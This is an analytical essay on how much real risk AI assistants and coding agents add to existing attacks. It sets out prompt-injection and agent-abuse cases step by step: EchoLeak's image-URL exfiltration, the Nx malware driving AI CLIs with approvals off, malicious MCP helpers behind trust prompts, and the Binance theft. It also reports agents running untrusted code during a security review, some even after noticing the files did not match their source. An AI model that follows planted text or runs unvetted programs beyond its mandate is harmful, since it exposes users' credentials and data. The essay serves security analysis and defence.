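The company never gave the malware's author permission to read the user's mail. If the malware operates the assistant, its author influences what the assistant does, so each of the assistant's actions escalates privilege. Conflux would probably not detect this, because its records would show the requests as the user's. But the attack may add almost nothing to the expected harm, because the malware runs as the user and the operating system already lets it read the mail. Miller and Shapiro raised the same problem with Solitaire, which could search a player's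 email for something to sell without breaking any of the system's rules.

The employee is the opposite case. Suppose the company lets its staff open any customer record, and a dishonest employee would need months to copy them all by hand. An agent that copies them in an afternoon does only what the employee is already permitted to do, but it may make the theft worth attempting. The definition would leave out this added risk, which comes from the agent's speed.

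An estimate of marginal risk should therefore begin with what attackers are able to do, because expected harm depends on it. Looking at what they are permitted to do still helps to find cases to examine. When an action escalates privilege, someone has used the agent to get past a rule the company considered worth writing down, and the next step is to find out whether that person could have got past it without the agent.

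### An honest invoice and a false summary

Suppose the company also lets its assistant pay bills, and the user asks it to pay everything due this week. A supplier's invoice determines the amount. The supplier has no permission to move the company's money, so the payment counts as privilege escalation under the Conflux definition, even though the user asked for it. The same problem arises when the assistant replies to a customer's email, because the customer's question shapes the reply and the customer has no permission to send mail from the user's address. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a way for one principal to delegate a limited permission to another, but they have not enabled it in the running system.

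Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection more narrowly, requiring both an unauthorised source and an action that doesn't serve the user's task. A recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake something at 350°F is not an injection, even though a stranger wrote it, because following it serves the user's task. The honest invoice isn't an injection either, for the same reason.

Siu and colleagues' formal condition accepts an outside instruction whenever the resulting action serves the task. In another of their examples, a recipe website tells the agent which of the user's payment methods to use for the ingredients. They call this a security violation, but their condition would accept it because the purchase serves the task. An invoice with a fraudster's account number could also pass if the system judges only whether the agent is paying a bill.

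Gallo asks whether the person who began the request was entitled to cause the result, even if they could not produce it themselves. Someone who buys a book causes a payment gateway to move money without access to the bank's systems. On this view, the user's request can justify paying the honest invoice. If the request authorises "paying invoices" and no one has specified which accounts may be paid, it can also justify paying the dishonest one.

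Checking the individual values deals with much of this. Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, limits the amount and accepts only destinations the operator has approved. An invoice can then influence how much the company pays, up to the limit, but can't add a new account. A supplier might still inflate the bill, but suppliers could already do that when a person paid the invoices.

A false summary can cause harm without any forbidden action. For example, a supplier's email could get the assistant to tell the user that a contract can be cancelled next month, when the deadline is tomorrow. The assistant is allowed to read the email and show the user a summary, and it does nothing else. The user misses the deadline, and no check on payments, files or outgoing mail would have prevented that.

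Companies already try to influence assistants' advice. Microsoft found more than 50 distinct hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, placed behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When someone clicks, the prompt instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. A system could block the action of saving that memory, but if the attempt succeeds, the harm comes later, through advice that the user has no particular reason to doubt, on subjects such as health or finance.

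### Whether injection is the bug

The summary fits poorly with a view that many security researchers find attractive. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Joseph Thacker, who finds flaws in AI products for bounties, argues that injection is usually a delivery mechanism. He estimates that about 95% of the time, the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after it reads the malicious text. His three examples involve an application that answers questions about a user's email. In each, the attacker sends an email, and the user later asks for a summary.

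In one case, the application displays images from any website. The planted text gets the model to include an image in its summary, and when the user's browser loads the image, the browser sends private information to the attacker's server. Thacker would have the application ask before loading anything external, or load images only from a short list of trusted sites. In another case, the assistant can send email and sends the summary to the attacker. The fix is to require the user's approval for outgoing messages. In the last case, the assistant can fetch web pages, and it includes the summary in its request to the attacker's site. The safest fix is to remove web access. Developers could also require approval for each request, or allow only addresses that the user has supplied.

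The same email could exploit all three weaknesses, but each needs its own fix. Thacker complains that companies sometimes reject reports of them as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. He recommends naming the faulty permission in the report instead, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

Thacker accepts that injection is a vulnerability in its own right when an AI reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can get text into the logs may cause the AI to overlook a real intrusion. This can do harm even if the AI has no dangerous tools, because people rely on its judgement. A person could review every log entry, but then there would be little reason to have the AI. The false summary belongs with this exception, which suggests that his 5% could grow as people rely more on what assistants tell them.

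Thacker's friend Daniel Miessler disagrees about the other 95% as well. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) compares an AI application to the Pope, who is vulnerable when he walks through crowds of strangers, even if his job requires it and everyone has accepted the risk. Miessler argues that a model's inability to separate instructions from data is likewise part of an application's total risk, whether or not anyone can fix it. He adds that the industry classes SQL injection as a vulnerability for much the same reason.

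One objection is that crowds are a condition of the Pope's work, and that the vulnerability would be poor screening or a lack of bulletproof glass. Miessler replies that this view discourages people from looking for alternatives. The Pope could appear as a hologram, and engineers might find an architecture that separates instructions from data. But he agrees with Thacker that a bug bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because bounty programmes exist to fix particular problems, while a company's security engineers have to consider the whole system.

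Given that concession, Miessler and Thacker disagree mostly about what to call the problem, and the name does not change the expected harm. An estimate of that harm has to include the chance that the model obeys planted text, which is Miessler's concern. It also has to include the chance that the resulting action succeeds and the damage it would do, which Thacker's repairs reduce. Microsoft (2025) addresses both concerns with tools that detect injections, and consent steps and fixed rules that block known methods of exfiltration.

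Mellafe Zuvic's results show that a model can attempt harmful actions far more often than those actions succeed. In tests where the planted text presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Two of the cheaper models then ran a simulated payment agent, and each tried to make an unauthorised payout in all ten trials. ScopeGate, which checks payments against fixed rules, blocked every one. Fixed rules can also have bugs. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the comparison with the spending limit failed to catch.

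Thacker's advice to report each faulty permission separately makes sense for repairs, but it can mislead someone estimating risk. If the email application has all three weaknesses he describes, blocking images may reduce the expected harm very little, because the attacker can have the assistant send an email instead. Making the model obey planted text half as often would make all three routes less reliable. The AI that reads security logs may have no permission to remove, and the estimate of its risk depends mainly on how often the model is fooled.

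## Attackers who already run code on the machine

Malware running as the user has more starting access than a colleague or a stranger, so the argument from equivalent access should be strongest here. It is often sound, as it was for malware that could already read the user's mail on the disk. But an AI tool can still help such an attacker by saving effort, hiding the attacker's activity, collecting data that the machine did not hold before, or reaching accounts that the malware could not use on its own.

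### What an AI tool can add

Malware is good at finding files with predictable names, such as those where browsers save passwords. A contract worth stealing could have any name, but an agent can read files and judge which ones matter. As with the 1,000 mailboxes, using the agent saves the attacker less work if they have their own model.

An agent can also help attackers avoid detection. Security software looks for unfamiliar programs and odd behaviour, but a coding agent routinely reads hundreds of files and runs commands. If malware gets the agent to do its searching, the activity may look like a programmer's normal work. Security researchers call the use of trusted programs already on the machine "living off the land", and a researcher featured in Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes the abuse of AI agents as an evolution of it. Effort and concealment are both relevant to premise 4,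 which covers cost, stealth and scale.

New data and new reach affect whether premise 3, about access, holds. An assistant may keep a history of conversations, an index of the user's files or a record of the screen. This store did not exist before the AI system did, so it is not part of the attacker's starting access. Malware can often read the store directly, without attacking the AI, but that does not make premise 3 hold.

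It is harder to judge whether an assistant extends an attacker's reach. The assistant may have access to services elsewhere, such as a customer database, but malware can often use those services too, because the browser stores the data that keeps the user logged in. The assistant extends the attacker's reach when it has wider permissions than the user's own accounts, for instance because it runs on the company's servers.

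### The Nx compromise

Nx is a set of tools for building software projects, which programmers download from npm, a public registry of code packages. In August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows and stole a password-like token that let them publish new versions of Nx. Their versions contained a script that ran as soon as a programmer installed the package on Linux or macOS. The attackers could therefore run code with the programmer's permissions before any AI was involved.

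The security company Wiz studied more than a thousand of the leaks that followed. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the script itself collected tokens for npm and for GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. It also took environment variables, settings that often contain passwords. Then it looked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval requests turned off and asked it to list files that might be worth stealing. The script published what it collected in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* calls this use of AI tools new for malware that spreads through software packages.

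About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools. Most of those had Claude, while roughly 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Q. Claude refused the request almost a quarter of the time. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because its default settings restricted it to its working folder. Other runs failed for reasons such as an account with no credit left. The attackers used at least three versions of the request over time, and one that falsely described the search as authorised security work led to refusals.

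Even when an AI tool complied, it often found nothing useful. Many searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the AI step stole data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz counted more than 20,000 stolen files from 225 users, but found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in them. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 such secrets, so the AI tools contributed at most about 5%.

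The true marginal share is probably lower. The first version of the request was largely a list of file and folder names associated with cryptocurrency wallets and keys, and an ordinary script could have searched for those. (Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data.) But most of the working secrets in the files were for cloud platforms and AI services, and a programmer who didn't use AI would have had no AI keys to steal.

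The worst damage came later, when the attackers made public more than 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. They did this with GitHub tokens that the script had taken directly, without using the AI tools. Wiz found thousands of working credentials in the repositories.

There is also little sign that the AI tools helped the attackers hide. Wiz thinks this kind of malware may evade some detection because it is new and flexible, though it is also less reliable. But Wiz's *nx package supply chain compromise delivers data stealing malware* reports that these attackers put stolen data in public repositories with a recognisable name, and that their script tried to shut down the computer whenever the victim opened a new terminal window. Wiz notified more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority had not known they were affected, mostly because the evidence was in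 employees' own GitHub accounts, which their employers' logs did not cover.

For Nx, premise 3 held almost completely, because each AI tool ran with permissions that the script already had. Premise 4 was slightly off, because the tools saved the attackers from writing a better search and found a few dozen extra secrets. The same attack could find more secrets today, since a current agent is less likely to search the wrong folder, although it might also refuse more often.

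### Recall and the months before the infection

Microsoft's Recall is a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and stores both on the computer, so that users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for a new class of PCs. On a machine with 256 gigabytes of storage, Recall would use up to 25 gigabytes by default, enough for about three months of screenshots.

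Microsoft first defended Recall by saying that its screenshots never left the computer and that Windows encrypted the disk. Others used a version of the argument from equivalent access. They said that malware able to read Recall's files could already log keystrokes, take its own screenshots and steal saved passwords, so Recall hardly mattered once the computer was compromised.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, replied that disk encryption protects a stolen laptop but not one that is switched on, because any program the user runs can open the files normally. In the preview version he tested, Recall stored the extracted text in an ordinary database in the user's folders. Beaumont ran a commonly available type of password-stealing malware, adapted to take Recall's data as well. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes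 to respond, and by then it had already taken the data. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free tool called TotalRecall that copied the database and searched it.

The "already compromised" defence was right that the attacker already had access, but it used the wrong baseline. Malware can normally record the screen only from the time it arrives. With the original Recall, it could also get the previous three months, including messages the user had since deleted and documents they had read but never saved. Beaumont's test illustrates the difference. If security software removes a screen recorder after ten minutes, the attacker gets ten minutes of recording. In the same time, malware could copy Recall's whole archive. Premise 3 failed because the history gave the attacker something new, and premise 4 failed because the malware no longer had to stay on the machine and watch.

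Microsoft changed Recall's design before its general release in April 2025. In June 2024 it announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and then postponed the launch. By September it had redesigned Recall to encrypt the screenshots and decrypt them only inside an isolated area of memory, after the user signs in with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Access expires after a while, and Microsoft said this would restrict malware that tried to "ride along" with the user's sign-in.

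Hagenah released a new version of his tool in April 2026. He considered the encrypted store itself sound, but malware running as the user could wait for the user to unlock Recall, then take the data once it had left the store for display. Microsoft had already closed his report, saying he had not bypassed a security boundary.

That decision fits Microsoft's published rules, since Windows does not generally promise to protect a user's programs from one another. But Recall still adds some risk, because someone who turns it on creates an archive that would not otherwise exist, and malware may still get some of it. The redesign has made this much less likely, because many users have no archive and because malware has to survive undetected until the user next opens Recall. Premise 3 still fails for people who use the feature, since malware could get up to as many months of records as they keep.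 Premise 4 is now stronger, because an attacker who has to wait for the user loses much of the advantage of speed.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Binance's first public explanation, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but not AI. Four days later the company published a longer report, in which it said one of its own AI tools had played a part.

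*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives Binance's account. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, called Engineer A in the account, clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

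In September they offered a fake job to another engineer, B, who downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer. The assignment was a code repository that ran malicious code during setup, which let the attackers run commands on the machine. On 20 October they used B's computer to get into an internal AI tool, which they then used to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, C. On A's machine they found a token that let them deploy software on Binance's systems. On 29 October they logged on to C's computer, used A's stolen credentials to deploy their own program, and started emptying the wallets.

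Some accounts give AI a larger role than this. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, notes that Engineer A was trying to install an AI coding tool at the time of the June infection. This seems incidental, since programmers install Homebrew for many reasons and the malicious advertisement would have worked on any of them. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the attackers used the internal AI tool to take control of the wallets. In the more detailed timeline, they used the tool to get onto two engineers' computers, then used stolen credentials to get from there to the wallets.

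Before they reached the tool, the attackers could run code on B's work computer and knew whom to target next. They could no longer use A's June credentials, which Binance had replaced. The published account does not show that they could already get into A's new computer or C's. *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, cites a person familiar with the theft who said that only a limited number of engineers have direct access to the wallets. So the tool appears to have extended the attackers' access from B's computer, which could not be used to empty the wallets, to A's and C's, which together could.

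How it did so is not public. Binance has not explained what the tool was for or what permissions it had. The attackers may have planted text for its model to read, posed as Engineer B and given it instructions, or exploited an ordinary bug in the software around it. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests its permissions were too broad, but a company might do the same after any break-in. If B could already log in to colleagues' machines, the tool would only have made the attack more convenient.

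Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the tool was the only new thing about the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps: a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he says. He thinks people have rarely asked what hackers can do with the AI their victims use, despite spending years asking what hackers can do with AI.

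Segal is probably right about the novelty, and Binance's account supports his list. But the novelty of a step doesn't show how much it contributed to the attack. The deployment token was an old-fashioned mistake, and without it the attackers might not have reached the wallets even with control of both computers. The AI tool might have been replaceable, since these attackers had already got onto one engineer's machine with an advertisement and another's with a job offer, and could have tried something similar on C.

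Suppose *q* is the probability that the attackers would have carried out the same theft without the AI tool. The tool then accounts for (1 − *q*) × $6.3 billion of the loss. That is $3.15 billion if *q* was 50%, and $630 million even if *q* was 90%. Authorities and other companies had helped to freeze or intercept about $2.85 billion by 3 November. If Binance recovers all of that, the two figures fall to about $1.7 billion and $345 million.

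No one has published enough to determine *q*. On the company's account, premise 3 failed because code execution on B's computer did not by itself give the attackers control of A's and C's. Premise 4 very likely failed too, since the alternative was to deceive two more engineers, one of whom had been fooled only four months earlier and might have been more careful. The argument from equivalent access would be a valid defense of the tool only if the attackers had another way onto those machines that was just as fast and as hard to detect. With billions of dollars at stake, even a small advantage over the next best route would be worth a great deal.

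## Code repositories and the meaning of consent

Building a project runs the repository's code with the user's permissions, so an attacker who wrote that code gains little by also hijacking the user's AI agent. If the user only reads the files, the attacker can do almost nothing without the agent. The attacker's existing access therefore depends on what the user decides to do with the repository, and makers of coding agents treat that decision as consent.

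### Why code editors ask about trust

Dias (2021) explains in *Workspace Trust* that contributors to a project have to trust its authors, because installing, building, testing and debugging the project all run its code. Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft code editor Dias works on, can also run a project's code at less obvious moments. For example, it may load the project's copy of a linter, a tool that checks code for mistakes, instead of the user's.

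The editor's developers first added a separate permission prompt for each of these openings, but new openings kept turning up and the prompts annoyed users. In 2021 they introduced Workspace Trust, a single prompt for a whole folder in which users say whether they trust its authors. The editor can't tell whether code is malicious, but the user often knows where it came from. Users who say no can still read and edit the files in Restricted Mode, which is meant to prevent the project's code from running automatically.

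The team had wanted to delay the question until a feature needed trust. In testing, people ignored the notification and thought they had broken the editor, so Microsoft made the editor ask as soon as someone opened a new folder. Microsoft has since moved back toward the original plan, in a change that GitHub (2026) lists among the editor's June releases. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* page, new folders now open in Restricted Mode by default, and AI agents don't run there until the user trusts the folder.

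### One keypress in four coding agents

Coding agents that run in a terminal prompt the user with a similar question. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 study by the security company Adversa AI, examines what can happen after the user answers yes in Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

All four agents can use helper programs, which connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A helper might query a database or check code style. A project's settings can specify which helpers to start, so that everyone on a team gets the same tools. But a malicious author can specify any program. Once the user accepts the trust prompt, the agent starts that program with the user's full permissions and no sandbox. The program can then read login keys and the source code of other projects before the model has done anything. The attack involves no prompt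 injection, because the author doesn't need to influence the model.

In all four agents the preselected answer is to trust the folder, so pressing Enter is enough. The prompts differ in what they disclose.

| Agent | Prompt mentions helper programs | Prompt lists them by name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Careful users can check Gemini CLI's list of helpers, although an attacker can give a malicious helper an ordinary name. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that a project's settings could run code, and it let users trust the folder with the helpers turned off. The newer prompt disclosed less when Adversa AI tested it. It asks whether this is "a project you created or one you trust" and says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Adversa AI objects that a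 helper can reach any file the user can, not only those in that folder.

Companies can block these helpers on all their machines through centrally managed settings. But Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he has not often seen companies do so.

### Whether pressing Enter is consent

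Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report. It holds that the trust prompt is the security boundary for a project's entire configuration, and that a user who accepts the prompt has consented to everything in that configuration. On this view, the boundary is working as designed if a helper starts after the user accepts.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there, but argues that the consent is uninformed. It says a reasonable user would take "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside, and would not expect programs to start immediately with access to everything else. It also thinks Anthropic is inconsistent. If a project's settings would let Claude use its built-in tools without asking, Claude Code shows a red warning and preselects the option to exit. Settings that start a program of the author's choice get no such warning, even though the program runs without any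 decision by Claude. Anthropic replied that the two kinds of setting operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence.

Anthropic does fix flaws that let code run before the user has answered the trust prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, describe one they found in *Caught in the Hook*. A repository's author could approve the project's helpers in advance, and Claude Code started them while the trust prompt was still open. In their demonstration, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered prompt. They reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it within three weeks. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

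The helpers in that attack had the same permissions as those in TrustFall, so the difference was whether the user had agreed yet. Anthropic has made the same distinction in other cases, fixing two flaws that took effect without the user's agreement. One, covered by an advisory in GitLab's database, let a package manager's settings run code before the user accepted the prompt. The other, described in OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), let a repository's author put Claude Code into a permissive mode without the prompt appearing.

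But Anthropic did act on Donenfeld and Vanunu's first report, in July 2025, which was about commands that ran after the user had accepted the prompt. At the time, the prompt said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so Donenfeld and Vanunu had expected Claude Code to ask again. Anthropic added a clearer warning and published a security advisory. Adversa AI objects to the removal of a similar warning, which is a stronger case than a general complaint that people don't read prompts.

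Even fully informed consent would not settle the marginal risk, though, because the trust prompt is part of the agent, so nobody sees or accepts it in the baseline. A user who knowingly accepts the prompt may be responsible for what follows, and that may be a good reason for Anthropic to close the report, but the author has still gained code execution through the agent. Premise 3 of the argument from equivalent access holds only if the author would have gained it anyway, most often because the user was about to build the project. In that case, TrustFall adds very little, however badly the prompt is worded.

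Some agents have let repositories run code without any consent. In September 2026 the security company Manifold Security published an attack that worked on seven coding agents. The blogger paddo (2026) explains in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that the agents ran Git, a program that tracks changes to code, as soon as they opened a folder, and that a repository's own settings can make Git run a command. The victim has to receive the folder as a zip file or something similar, because ordinary cloning doesn't copy those settings.

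Visual Studio Code had fixed the same problem in 2021 by waiting for the user to trust the folder before running Git. Anthropic had fixed one route by September, but another, through a paid review feature, was still open. According to an October changelog entry (Anthropic, 2026), this feature now checks for trust first.

How much risk the agent adds here also depends on the programmer's terminal. A security researcher warned in 2022 that terminals set up to show the current Git branch had the same problem. A programmer with a vulnerable terminal might have run the attacker's command just by entering the folder, in which case the agent added no risk.

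### Changes that arrive after the user has agreed

A user can agree to trust a folder long before a malicious file arrives in it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes an open-source maintainer who trusts the project's folder when it contains only the maintainer's own code. Months later, a stranger submits a pull request, or proposed change, that adds a helper program to the project's settings. The maintainer switches to the branch containing the change to review it. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, the helper program starts before the maintainer has read the change or typed anything.

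Anthropic told Immersive Labs that this was also working as designed. Trust in a folder covers anything the user later loads into it, including other branches. Anthropic called this "the same model used by VS Code's own Workspace Trust", which doesn't prompt the user again when new content arrives. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* likewise finds that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI prompt the user for trust only once.

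Immersive Labs agrees that the comparison is accurate but thinks the trust model is wrong, because trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. Visual Studio Code users who decline to trust a folder can still read it in Restricted Mode, whereas people who decline Claude Code's prompt can't use it on that folder. An editor can also run code from a trusted folder, such as a linter, so Immersive Labs overstates the difference when it argues that opening an agent can run code, unlike opening a file in an editor.

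Without an agent, a cautious maintainer would read the change first, perhaps on GitHub's website, and run it only if it looked safe. The stranger gains by getting code to run before this review. A less cautious maintainer would load the branch and run its tests immediately, giving the stranger the same access without any AI.

Immersive Labs proposes that Claude Code record a fingerprint of each settings file when the user grants trust, and ask again if a file changes. It admits that some users would click through the new prompt. Documentation that Anthropic had published by November 2026 describes a separate approval prompt for a project's helpers in interactive sessions. It also says that Claude Code's commands for listing helpers ignore approvals stored in a repository until the user trusts the folder. This suggests that once the user trusts the folder, the repository's author may still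 be able to supply both a helper and its approval.

### Build servers, where nobody sees the prompt

A build server automatically builds and tests proposed changes to a project, and some projects also use an agent there to review them. No one is at a terminal, so Claude Code can't show the trust prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, it loads a project's helpers without asking in these runs.

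Adversa AI demonstrated the consequences on a test project, where a branch with a malicious settings file caused the build server to send its environment variables to an outside address. The variables included a dummy password that the researchers had planted, but a real server might hold the keys for signing or releasing software. *GitInject* (2026) describes a related attack in which an outsider's pull request adds a file of standing instructions that the agent treats as authoritative. Attackers can reach some agents on build servers through a public issue, without submitting any code.

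The person who set up the server agreed to run an agent on future changes without knowing what they would contain or who would write them. Nobody agreed to the settings in the malicious branch, so consent can't justify any of this.

The attacker may still have gained nothing. Testing a change normally means running it, so an outsider's pull request can run code even on a build server that uses no AI. A careful project runs those tests on a machine without valuable credentials. If the agent runs there too, with the same access, attacking the agent adds almost nothing. But if the project's owner gives the agent keys that the tests don't have, the attacker gains the use of those keys. The agent also adds risk if it starts work on changes that would otherwise have waited for a maintainer's approval. Adversa AI recommends running the agent only on reviewed branches and keeping production credentials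 off its machine.

### A security review that ran the code

People sometimes give an agent a repository because they don't trust the code in it. Researchers at the AI Now Institute tested this in their *Friendly Fire* study (2026). They took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations, and added a malicious program. They also edited the documentation to recommend a security check that would launch the program. When they asked an agent to perform security testing on the modified copy, it ran the program without asking the user.

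The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran on Linux without plugins, MCP helpers or custom settings. Claude Code was in auto mode and Codex in auto-review, in which an AI classifier approves many of the commands that would otherwise need a person's approval. The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models unchanged. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the new files were not part of the official library but ran the program anyway. Opus 4.8 sometimes ran the program even after detecting that it didn't match its supposed source code.

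The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested and may resist the attack better. Claude Code stopped a cruder attempt by the maintainer of a different library, who had planted an instruction to delete code.

However, the conditions for the attack have become more common. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's security documentation. Anthropic doesn't promise that auto mode will stop attackers. When a researcher found a way to break it in August, paddo reports, Anthropic called it a convenience feature, not a security boundary. The Friendly Fire attack falls outside both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies.

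A library's author can run code on the machine of anyone who installs and uses the library, but doesn't have equivalent access to the machine of a reviewer who is still deciding whether to install it. The review is meant to find out whether the code is safe to run, so starting it can't count as permission to run the code. The AI Now researchers also say their attack doesn't require the user to accept the trust prompt. A classifier that failed to detect the danger gave the approval, and the reviewer never made the decision.

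A request to test a library's security doesn't imply permission to run an unknown program on a computer that holds the reviewer's passwords. The researchers did ask for security testing, which often involves running software, but a human tester would normally run suspicious code on an isolated machine. The attack might still meet Siu and colleagues' condition for a legitimate outside instruction, that the action serves the user's task, since running a security checker looks like part of a security test.

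The AI Now Institute recommends against letting an agent that can run arbitrary code read any untrusted material. It doubts that sandboxes are enough, because attackers have found ways out of them, including Claude Code's sandbox. The recommendation seems too strict for most reviewers, because an imperfect sandbox still makes a successful attack less likely, and a disposable machine with no credentials leaves much less to steal.

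### What the reader would have done without the agent

A better test than consent is whether the project's authors would have gained the same power from the victim's ordinary behaviour without the agent. Consent is still useful evidence, because someone who trusts the authors will probably build the project. But the test can give different answers for two people who accept the same prompt.

| Reader | Ordinary behaviour without the agent | What the author gains from the agent |
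|---|---|---|
| Contributor to the project | Builds and tests it on a laptop | Almost nothing |
| Job applicant with a test assignment | Runs it to complete the assignment | Almost nothing |
| Cautious maintainer | Reads a stranger's change before running it | Code execution before the maintainer reads it |
| Security reviewer | Reads the files, or runs them on an isolated machine | Code execution on the reviewer's own machine |
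| Owner of a build server | Tests changes without access to secrets | Any secrets that the agent can reach |

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) gives a take-home interview as an example of a repository that someone might be asked to open in a coding agent. An attack through such a repository often doesn't need the agent. According to Binance's account of the October 2026 theft, the fake test assignment ran its malicious code during setup, which an applicant would normally have to complete with or without an agent.

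The author's access also depends on where the code runs. Some programmers build unfamiliar projects only inside a container, which limits what the code can reach. If one of these programmers opens the same project with an agent directly on a laptop, the author gains access to everything else on the laptop, even though the programmer had always intended to run the code.

A reader's ordinary behaviour includes using other tools. A reviewer without an agent might have used a conventional security scanner, and some scanners also run project code. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* page warns that its scanner may run project code while collecting information about dependencies, so the scanner first asks the user to trust the project. The agent may add little risk for a reviewer who would have accepted that request on the same laptop.

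The baseline can also change while the agent stays the same. Before June 2026, people who opened a folder in Visual Studio Code had to answer the trust question straight away, and many probably said yes so they could start reading. Now they can read before answering. If fewer of them trust malicious projects as a result, an agent that runs a project's code on opening adds more risk than it used to.

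Most malicious repositories reach both people who would have run the code anyway and people who would not. Suppose that 1,000 people open one with an agent and accept its prompt, and that 700 of them would otherwise have built the project on the same machine. Using the agent then causes 300 of the 1,000 compromises. The share would be much smaller for sample code that nearly everyone runs, and close to 100% for a suspicious library that people open only to check whether it is safe.

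## Emails and shared documents

An email usually contains only text, unlike a repository, which supplies programs that somebody may run, so the sender's starting access is small and easy to describe. Researchers have published attacks on assistants from Microsoft, Google and Slack in enough detail to compare that starting access with what the sender can do once an assistant has read the message.

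### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history for relevant material, then gives the model that material along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can use Copilot, and it can read only what the employee asking can read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by the middle of 2024.

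In January 2025 a research group called Aim Labs found that a stranger could get a company's data out of Copilot by emailing one of the company's employees. The group published the attack in June under the name EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Before Copilot, the stranger could write to the employee and hope for a careless reply. The stranger had no account at the company and couldn't ask Copilot anything. Copilot could read a great deal, but unlike the mail assistant in the earlier example, it couldn't send email. The data left through the way Copilot displayed its answers. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack as follows.

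1. The stranger sent an email that read like ordinary business addressed to the employee. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work.
3. Copilot's search judged the email relevant and put it in the same text as the company's own material. Ravia's email covered many subjects, so that it would match many questions.
4. The model followed the planted instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in front of it and put that information into the web address of an image in its answer.
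5. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, through a Microsoft service that it was allowed to contact. That service passed the request, with the data in it, to the stranger's server.

Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen at most a broken image, and Copilot did not list the email among its sources.

Ravia's team had first found weaker versions of the attack. One needed the employee to click a link in Copilot's answer, and another to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar website. Phishing already depends on mistakes like these, and companies train their staff not to make them. The final version worked without any such mistake, and Ravia knew of no setting that an administrator could have changed to prevent it.

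By Ravia's account, EchoLeak could leak anything in the model's context to an outside attacker, but not the whole mailbox. The context included the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and details such as the names of the user and the company. The attacker therefore had to wait for the employee to ask Copilot a question, and the value of the stolen data depended heavily on what the employee asked about. An employee who gives away a password in an ordinary phishing attack may lose much more. But most employees don't give away their passwords, whereas EchoLeak could take data from an employee who used Copilot as Microsoft intended.

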